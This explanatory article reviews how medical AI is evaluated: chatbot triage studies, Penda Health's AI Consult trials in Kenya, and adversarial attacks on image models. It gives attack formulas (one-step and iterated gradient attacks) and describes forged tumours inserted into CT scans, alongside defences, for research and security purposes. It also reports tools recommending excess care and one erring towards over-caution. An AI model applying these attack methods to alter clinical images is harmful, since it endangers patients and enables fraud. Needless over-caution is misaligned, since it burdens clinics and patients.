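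The English results may not be typical of the market, because suppliers who expected to do badly may have stayed away. An earlier comparison of seven products on 23,724 American veterans was less encouraging. Retinal Physician reports that the products' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86% and that most did no better than human graders. The study did not name the products, so a hospital could not use it to choose one.

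## Chatbots moved from examination questions to patients

The sepsis and eye-screening models learned from particular hospitals' records and photographs, so researchers could test them on patients from elsewhere. A general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o learned from text from much of the internet, so external validation in the usual sense hardly applies to it. The more important gap is between the questions developers use to test the model and the messages it receives from people in a particular place.

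Developers have usually tested medical knowledge with licensing-examination questions and written cases. The writer of such a case has already selected the relevant facts and stated them clearly, whereas patients may not know which facts are relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap and demonstrates it with conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled messages and reveal a danger only gradually. Many people already ask chatbots about their own health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about personal symptoms or conditions.

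### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario the doctors agreed on the best of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

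The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. The last group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
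| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. Both groups chose the best action about equally often.

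The first three rows of the table show where the conversations lost information. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, and $k$ the share of those in which the participant keeps it. Let $e$ be the share of all answers in which participants name a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. Then:

$$\text{share of final answers with a relevant condition}=mk+e$$

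When participants used GPT-4o, it suggested a correct answer in 65.7% of cases ($m$), but participants gave a correct answer in under 34.5%. They therefore kept at most about 53% of its correct suggestions ($k$) and dropped at least about 47%. This loss was at least as large as the earlier fall in the model's own accuracy, from 94.7% to 65.7%, when people used it.

The first loss arose partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would normally ask for the rest. The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and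 the other to seek emergency care.

The second loss came when people had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar with newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models' answers to patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

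The participants in the Oxford study were acting out a script. Someone with a real headache might take more care over the conversation, or might be too frightened to do so. The scenarios also covered common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones.

### Why examination scores did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether the usual tests would have predicted how well people did when using the models. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a popular collection of medical examination questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

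A second language model can play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. In a test of this approach, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best action either every time or never. Across scenarios, their rate of naming a relevant condition had no relation to the rate among real people.

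So a developer could not have used either test to find out which scenarios were dangerous. An examination score shows whether the model has the knowledge, and a low score would be a good reason to stop. But even a high score does not show whether a patient will supply the necessary facts or recognise the right answer.

### A second reader in Nairobi's clinics

In Nairobi, trained staff used GPT-4o after questioning and examining the patient. Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics there, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o as the officer fills in each part of the record. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open. A red alert stays on the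 screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinical officers in each clinic, and each visit counted towards the group of the officer who saw the patient. Randomizing within clinics was sensible because the clinics serve different populations. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. The tool ran silently for the second group, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have received.

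A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know the study was about an AI tool. They gave each part of the visit a score from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

The paper reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. If $p_0$ is the error rate without the tool and $p_1$ the rate with it, these are $(p_0-p_1)/p_0$ and $1/(p_0-p_1)$. Multiplying them gives $1/p_0$, so the error rates follow:

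$$p_0=\frac{1}{\text{relative reduction}\times\text{visits per error avoided}}$$

| | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

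The gains are worthwhile for a tool that covers every kind of visit. If Penda used it for all of its 400,000 annual visits, it would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year. But the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits that used the tool.

The physicians could judge only what the officers had written down, and by the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. Part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. The ratings were also fairly noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study and selected the physicians, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

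### Fitting the tool to the clinics

Penda adapted AI Consult to Kenya by writing a prompt, the standing instructions that go to GPT-4o with each set of notes, rather than by fine-tuning the model. The prompt described the clinics, summarised the relevant treatment guidelines and gave examples of problems that deserved a red, yellow or green response.

Getting the timing right took several attempts. The first version, from February 2024, required an officer to click a button for advice, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes typing in an important part of the record.

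Penda also had to set alert thresholds, as hospitals do with sepsis models, but it used written examples instead of a number. Early versions gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Asking for these details was medically reasonable, but collecting them would have required too much change in how the officers worked, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also had to stop the model from recommending tests the clinics did not offer. When many officers used the tool at once, its responses became too slow to be useful, so engineers rewrote the software to bring the average wait below three seconds.

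Staff still ignored many of the alerts. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among officers who could see the alerts and among those who could not. In response, Penda coached officers, told them how they compared with their colleagues, and asked them to write their notes during the visit, since some had been finishing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

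The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Another clinic that installed the same model without this work might see little benefit. Officers wanted further changes, including closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks and more attention to which drugs they could get locally.

Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients' health. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the callers reached fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who got only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%),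 perhaps because they had received the medicines they expected.

A review of safety reports found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. In one case, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool produced several red alerts, including a recommendation to give oxygen. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

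### The randomised trial

Another group of researchers, including three from Penda who had worked on the first study, then ran a trial designed to measure patients' health (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

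Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which may be because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At Kawangware, for example, the AI group had 329 patients and the other group 24, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, though each was very uncertain. Overall, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with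 the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial confirmed that the tool improved the quality of care, which experts judged from the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Experts considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But the trial detected no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever.

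Visits in the first study took longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Most primary care patients recover anyway, which may be why better care did not produce better results. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so the tool had little room to help. Some benefits may also take more than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if she had not had AI Consult's advice. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. If such a case were missed, it could easily cause no trouble within two weeks, and the trial would then have counted it as a success.

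The study would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. The tool's effect elsewhere is also hard to predict. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so a clinic with weaker care might benefit more, but it might lack the electronic records and staff to make the tool work.

### Race, income, language and a reassuring remark

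A chatbot might also give different advice to different people with the same symptoms. Researchers can test this by repeating a case and changing only one detail, such as the patient's race. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* to test a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions.

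epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the patient's race, gender and access to care had no significant effect. This is encouraging, though a test with 960 answers could miss small differences. Playing down the symptoms, however, multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7. People often play down their symptoms innocently, so this weakness does not require anyone to deliberately give the chatbot false information.

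A favorable result for one chatbot may not apply to others. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, gave more intensive care to older and wealthier simulated patients. That care was not necessarily better, because it often recommended unnecessary tests and medicines.

Evidence on language is more limited. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model entirely in Japanese, using 30 descriptions of symptoms and 60 invented people who differed in age, finances, health literacy and other respects. The model continued to underrate warning signs of serious illness even when the researchers reduced the randomness in its answers. The same cases were not tested in English, so the study cannot show whether the language caused the errors.

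### Have newer chatbots solved the problem?

The Oxford participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were already old when the results appeared in 2026. Current models know far more medicine, but that alone would not obviously help, because the participants did badly even with models that could name a relevant condition in over 90% of cases. A newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. A similar Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared a chatbot with internet searches among 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Its results do not appear to be public yet.

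The first results for ChatGPT Health were poor. In Ramaswamy's test, it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also recommended too much care in 65% of cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench*.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply from March 2026, tested five leading models and did not reproduce the high rate of missed emergencies. It attributed much of the problem to the examination-style format of the original test. Patients do not write to a chatbot in that format, so the 52% may be a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would fail them. However, a better score on a more natural written case wouldn't show what happens when a patient leaves out the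 important symptom.

The errors also vary between products. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that mistakes by OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, tended towards too much caution. This caution is safer for the individual patient, but it can fill clinics with people who do not need to be there.

Google's AMIE addresses the first loss in the Oxford conversations more directly by asking patients about their symptoms and medical history. It also suggests possible diagnoses and writes a summary for the doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a test with 98 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston medical centre in 2025. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they found one invented statement and had to clarify medical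 points in five cases.

Zero stops in 98 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since:

$$(1-0.03)^{98}\approx0.05$$

The result suggests that a chatbot can collect a patient's history safely when a clinician is watching and a doctor's appointment follows. The Oxford finding still applies to people who consult a chatbot alone at home, because nobody there can correct the advice or make sure they act on it.

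## Altered scans that change a model's diagnosis

Deliberately altering scans can lower a model's accuracy much further than moving the model to a new hospital does. Researchers have made accurate models wrong on every image in a test by changing each pixel so slightly that the images looked the same to a person. They have also added realistic fake tumours to scans of healthy lungs, which deceived both radiologists and models.

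### How thousands of tiny changes add up

The simplest model to attack is a linear one, like Epic's first sepsis model. Suppose it reads a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and each pixel's brightness lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each brightness $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a risk:

$$s=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{50176}x_{50176},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

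A scan with a score of −2 has a predicted risk of 12%. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.0001, but they all push it in the same direction:

$$50{,}176\times0.01\times0.01\approx5.02$$

The score rises from −2 to about 3, and the predicted risk rises from 12% to 95%. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range, a difference that is very hard to see.

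Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be $\sqrt{50{,}176}\times0.0001\approx0.02$, and the risk would stay at about 12%. A model can therefore be accurate on grainy scans and still misdiagnose scans that an attacker has altered.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and extended the method to neural networks. A network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The one-step attack is:

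$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, and $\varepsilon$ sets its size. Developers use almost the same calculation in training to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

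The linear picture is only a rough guide to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. It also means that a gradient calculated at the original image soon goes out of date. The iterated attack, called projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

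$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big[x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big]$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The final image stays within the same limit as the one-step attack but usually causes more errors.

### Three diagnoses under attack

Finlayson and colleagues brought these attacks to wide attention in medicine with a 2018 preprint and a 2019 article in *Science*. They trained three models of the same type on public images, one each to detect diabetic retinopathy that needs a referral, a collapsed lung and melanoma. They then attacked the models with faint noise, using 20 steps of the iterated method, and with visible patches. The table gives the models' accuracy.

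| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, attacker knows the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, attacker does not | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, attacker knows the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, attacker does not | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

When the attacker knew the model, the faint noise pushed accuracy far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have caught them.

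The computed patches are easy to see, but a single one works on any image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could stick one on a camera lens to alter every photograph. In the control (last row), patches from real images that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer did much less harm, so covering part of the picture does not explain the effect.

The argument that someone would have a motive to alter images rested on billing. A Florida dermatologist had received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. In one hypothetical scenario, insurers required an algorithm to confirm from a photograph that surgery was necessary, and a dishonest dermatologist added noise to the photograph to get approval. This would work best in borderline cases, where a human reviewer could not say that the algorithm's answer was wrong. In a second hypothetical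 scenario, an insurer altered retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate a gradient directly. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute model, find image changes that fool it, and try the altered images on the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to rely on similar patterns.

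The table shows that attacks built on a substitute model were almost as damaging for retinal images as attacks built on the target itself, but less damaging for skin images, where the model kept 38% accuracy. However, Finlayson and colleagues gave their substitute the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might have to guess. The guess would have been fairly easy in 2018, when most successful medical image models came from a small set of networks first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) describes an attack on an unknown model as the most realistic setting. It studies how the transfer of attacks between models depends on shared ImageNet training and on differences between the attacker's data and the developer's.

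The type of network also matters. Older image models are mostly convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture and pick up fine detail such as edges. Transformers divide the picture into patches and learn how they relate to one another. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained one of each to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and tested both on tissue from 249 patients at another hospital. The table shows each network's AUROC under iterated attacks of increasing strength.

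| Model | Unaltered | Weak attack | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Convolutional, trained on attacked images | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, trained on attacked images | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Even the strong attack was nearly 100 times too faint for observers to notice. The convolutional network did worse still on stomach cancer, where its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000, so it ranked the cases in exactly the wrong order. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended that pathology switch to transformers, but their results suggest that transformers give little extra protection against larger changes. When they allowed much larger changes, close to what people can see, the iterated attack succeeded on 64% of images with the convolutional network and 61% with the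 transformer.

Pathology has since switched to transformers, and its models are still vulnerable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked seven current foundation models, all transformers. They used UNI2-h to compute one noise pattern, which took about 13 minutes, and added it to every image. UNI2-h's accuracy at identifying tissue types fell from 97% to 12%. The pattern also lowered Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%, although neither model was used to make it. Random noise within the same limits had a negligible effect.

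The two pathology studies are consistent, because Wang and colleagues seem to have allowed changes roughly 50 times larger than those in Ghaffari Laleh's strong attack. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but the added pattern was clearly visible in one of their other image collections. Accuracy fell less for whole slides. SlideChat, a model that answers questions about an entire slide, dropped from 54% to 49% accuracy overall, though its accuracy on oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79% to 61%.

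Other current models are also vulnerable to altered scans, even though newer models are generally more accurate on unaltered ones. Medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, fell to about 25% accuracy under the iterated attack in *SafeMed-R1* (2025). In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked a range of these models across six types of medical imaging, without access to the models' internal workings, and got wrong diagnoses that sounded clinically plausible.

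### Tumours that were never there

Faint noise doesn't change what a radiologist sees in a scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) changed the anatomy shown in the scan. They used generative adversarial networks, which DeGrave and colleagues also used to redraw chest X-rays. One network learned to fill a small gap in a lung scan with a realistic cancerous nodule, and another learned to fill it with healthy-looking tissue. Both matched the surrounding anatomy and the scanner's noise.

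Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the 30 scans with added tumours, and thought a third of those tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the 30 scans from which the researchers had removed tumours. A prize-winning cancer-detection model did about as badly, misdiagnosing all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

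Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only partly. In a second test with 20 scans, they still misdiagnosed most of the altered ones. In one place the paper puts the error rates at 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones, and in another at 70% and 90%. The radiologists also dismissed some real tumours as fakes. Cruder tampering was easier to spot. When a program pasted in tumours from other scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also rejected three real scans.

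Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did a similar experiment with mammograms from Pittsburgh. Altering the images changed a breast cancer model's diagnosis in 69% of the cases it had originally got right. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319. The model was fairly weak even on the original images, missing 30 of the 74 cancers.

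Five radiologists then judged whether each of several hundred mammograms was real. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and took the test again with new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted before | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
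| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues think this kind of training is promising, but the gains are small. Average accuracy across real and fake images was 64% both before and after training. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more fakes partly by becoming more suspicious of all images. In a clinic, where nearly all images are real, that would cause many false alarms.

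Image generators have made forgery easier since then. In a 2026 study, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or a specialised generator. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes without a warning, and once warned, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, according to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. Four language models scored between 57% and 85%. However, the fakes were entirely invented images, which a hospital could compare with the patient's earlier X-rays.

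Faint noise can make a model misread a scan, but a scan with a forged tumour really does show a tumour, so a model that reports cancer has read it correctly. Making models more robust therefore cannot solve the problem of forged tumours.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most successful practical defence against faint noise. Developers attack each training image, usually with the iterated method, and train the model to give the correct answer for the altered version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as finding the parameters with the lowest adversarial risk, which is the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause on each image.

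Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, which reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In the kidney cancer experiment, adversarial training raised the convolutional network's AUROC under the strong attack from 0.429 to 0.932 and lowered it by only 0.006 on unaltered images. The results were worse for stomach cancer, where the AUROC under strong attack rose from 0.000 to 0.595, not far above guessing, and the AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.782 to 0.754. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance.

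Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Let $q$ be the share of images that attackers alter, $c$ the accuracy that training costs on unaltered images and $g$ the accuracy it gains on altered ones. The model makes fewer errors overall only if:

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

If, for example, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 points on unaltered images and raised it by 60 points on altered ones, attackers would have to alter more than 14% of all images before the training improved overall accuracy. No hospital is likely to face that many. Errors that an attacker chooses may do more harm than ordinary ones, which would lower the threshold, but the loss of accuracy would still fall mostly on patients whose scans nobody has altered. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical conundrum. For the kidney cancer model, the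 loss was small enough that adversarial training looks worthwhile.

Another drawback is that nobody can be sure the protection will hold. Researchers have broken many defences by designing new attacks around them. Wang and colleagues tested a blurring filter that removed most of their noise pattern's effect but also blurred the tissue. When they computed a new pattern with the filter in place, accuracy fell again. Another published defence, which adds extra trained inputs to the model, barely helped UNI2-h and lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy under attack from 49% to 10%.

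### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing offers protection that a cleverer attack cannot break, within limits. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this answer can withstand. With two possible diagnoses, the certified radius is:

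$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. In the worst possible case, the probability of the original answer drops to:

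$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The answer stays the same as long as this is more than one half, which holds whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $R$. Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the model classifies 97.7% of noisy copies as benign. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2, the radius is about 1. No attack within that radius can change the answer. The computer estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so there is a small chance of error, which more copies can reduce.

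A radius of 1 is not very large. Changing a single pixel from black to white uses all of it. If the change is spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels in the earlier example, each pixel can change by only $1/\sqrt{50{,}176}\approx0.0045$, about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attack that raised the risk from 12% to 95% changed each pixel by 0.01, which gives it a length of 2.24, so the guarantee would not cover it.

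More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model gave a correct, certified answer for 37% of photographs at a radius of 1 and classified 57% of unaltered photographs correctly. At a radius of 3, these figures were 12% and 44%. A medical model with two possible answers has an easier task than an ImageNet model with a thousand, but the noise may hide fine detail that a radiologist needs.

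### Checking that a scan is the original

Hospitals can also protect the scan instead of the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner store a hash of each image as soon as it is taken. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reported in *Κι όμως το κάνουν!* (2026) that the 2026 X-ray study proposes adding a cryptographic signature to each image at the moment of capture. A signature also lets the recipient check which machine the image came from.

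This works equally well against faint noise and false tumours, and it does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. It cannot detect changes made before the image exists, such as a patch on the lens. Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which someone builds the noise pattern into glass slides during manufacture. They recommend that a pathologist who suspects tampering scan the slide again. A clean second scan would suggest that the tampering happened in the hospital's computers, while a second suspicious one would suggest a problem with the scanner or the glass.

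Software that looks for tampering is less dependable. Wang and colleagues trained a detector that recognised 99.8% of the images altered by their method and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 were altered, staff would get about 50 false alarms for each correct one. An attacker could also design a new pattern to avoid the detector, as the researchers did to get past the blurring filter.

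Basic network security may matter more than any of this. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archives exposed to the internet. In a test at a working hospital, they secretly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network and could intercept and change scans, which the hospital had not encrypted. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was not common practice. Encrypting this traffic would have blocked that attack, but not one by an employee with access to the archive.

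### Would anyone bother?

Many of these experiments assume an attacker who can alter a scan but has no simpler way to commit the fraud. A dishonest clinic could submit another patient's scan, write a false report or bill for a procedure it never performed. Practice Fusion's scheme to increase opioid prescriptions needed no mathematics. Criminals who break into a hospital's network can use ransomware to lock every file and demand money. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covers a 2026 conference where the writers of new American security guidelines for radiology spoke, and its title suggests that ransomware was their main concern.

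Zhou and colleagues add that an attack using faint noise may be easy for an expert to catch. If the model reports cancer and the radiologist sees a normal breast, the disagreement is a warning. This is a good argument wherever a doctor reads every scan, though a doctor who trusts the model too much might not act on the warning.

Finlayson and colleagues had already answered the point about swapping scans. Retinal photographs and X-rays are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether a scan matches the patient's earlier ones or has appeared in another claim, but faint noise leaves the distinctive features intact. The attacker in their examples also doesn't need to break into anything, because the clinic takes the photograph and sends it in. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration had just announced its approval of the first image-reading algorithm that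 could make a diagnosis without a clinician.

Their reply is convincing for a narrow set of cases, in which a clinic or company supplies the image and gains from a particular answer, and an algorithm decides without a person reviewing the image. Those cases could become more common as insurers and health services automate more decisions. In other cases, false tumours are the more serious threat, because a second opinion from a radiologist offers little protection against them.

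Some researchers instead object that pixel noise is a poor test of how models fail in practice. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that such noise may not resemble any plausible variation between X-rays, and uses an image generator to search for realistic variations that change the diagnosis. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, November 2026) bases one of its attacks on speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound pictures. Such tests can be useful even to a hospital that is never attacked, because an ordinary scanner might produce similar variations by chance.

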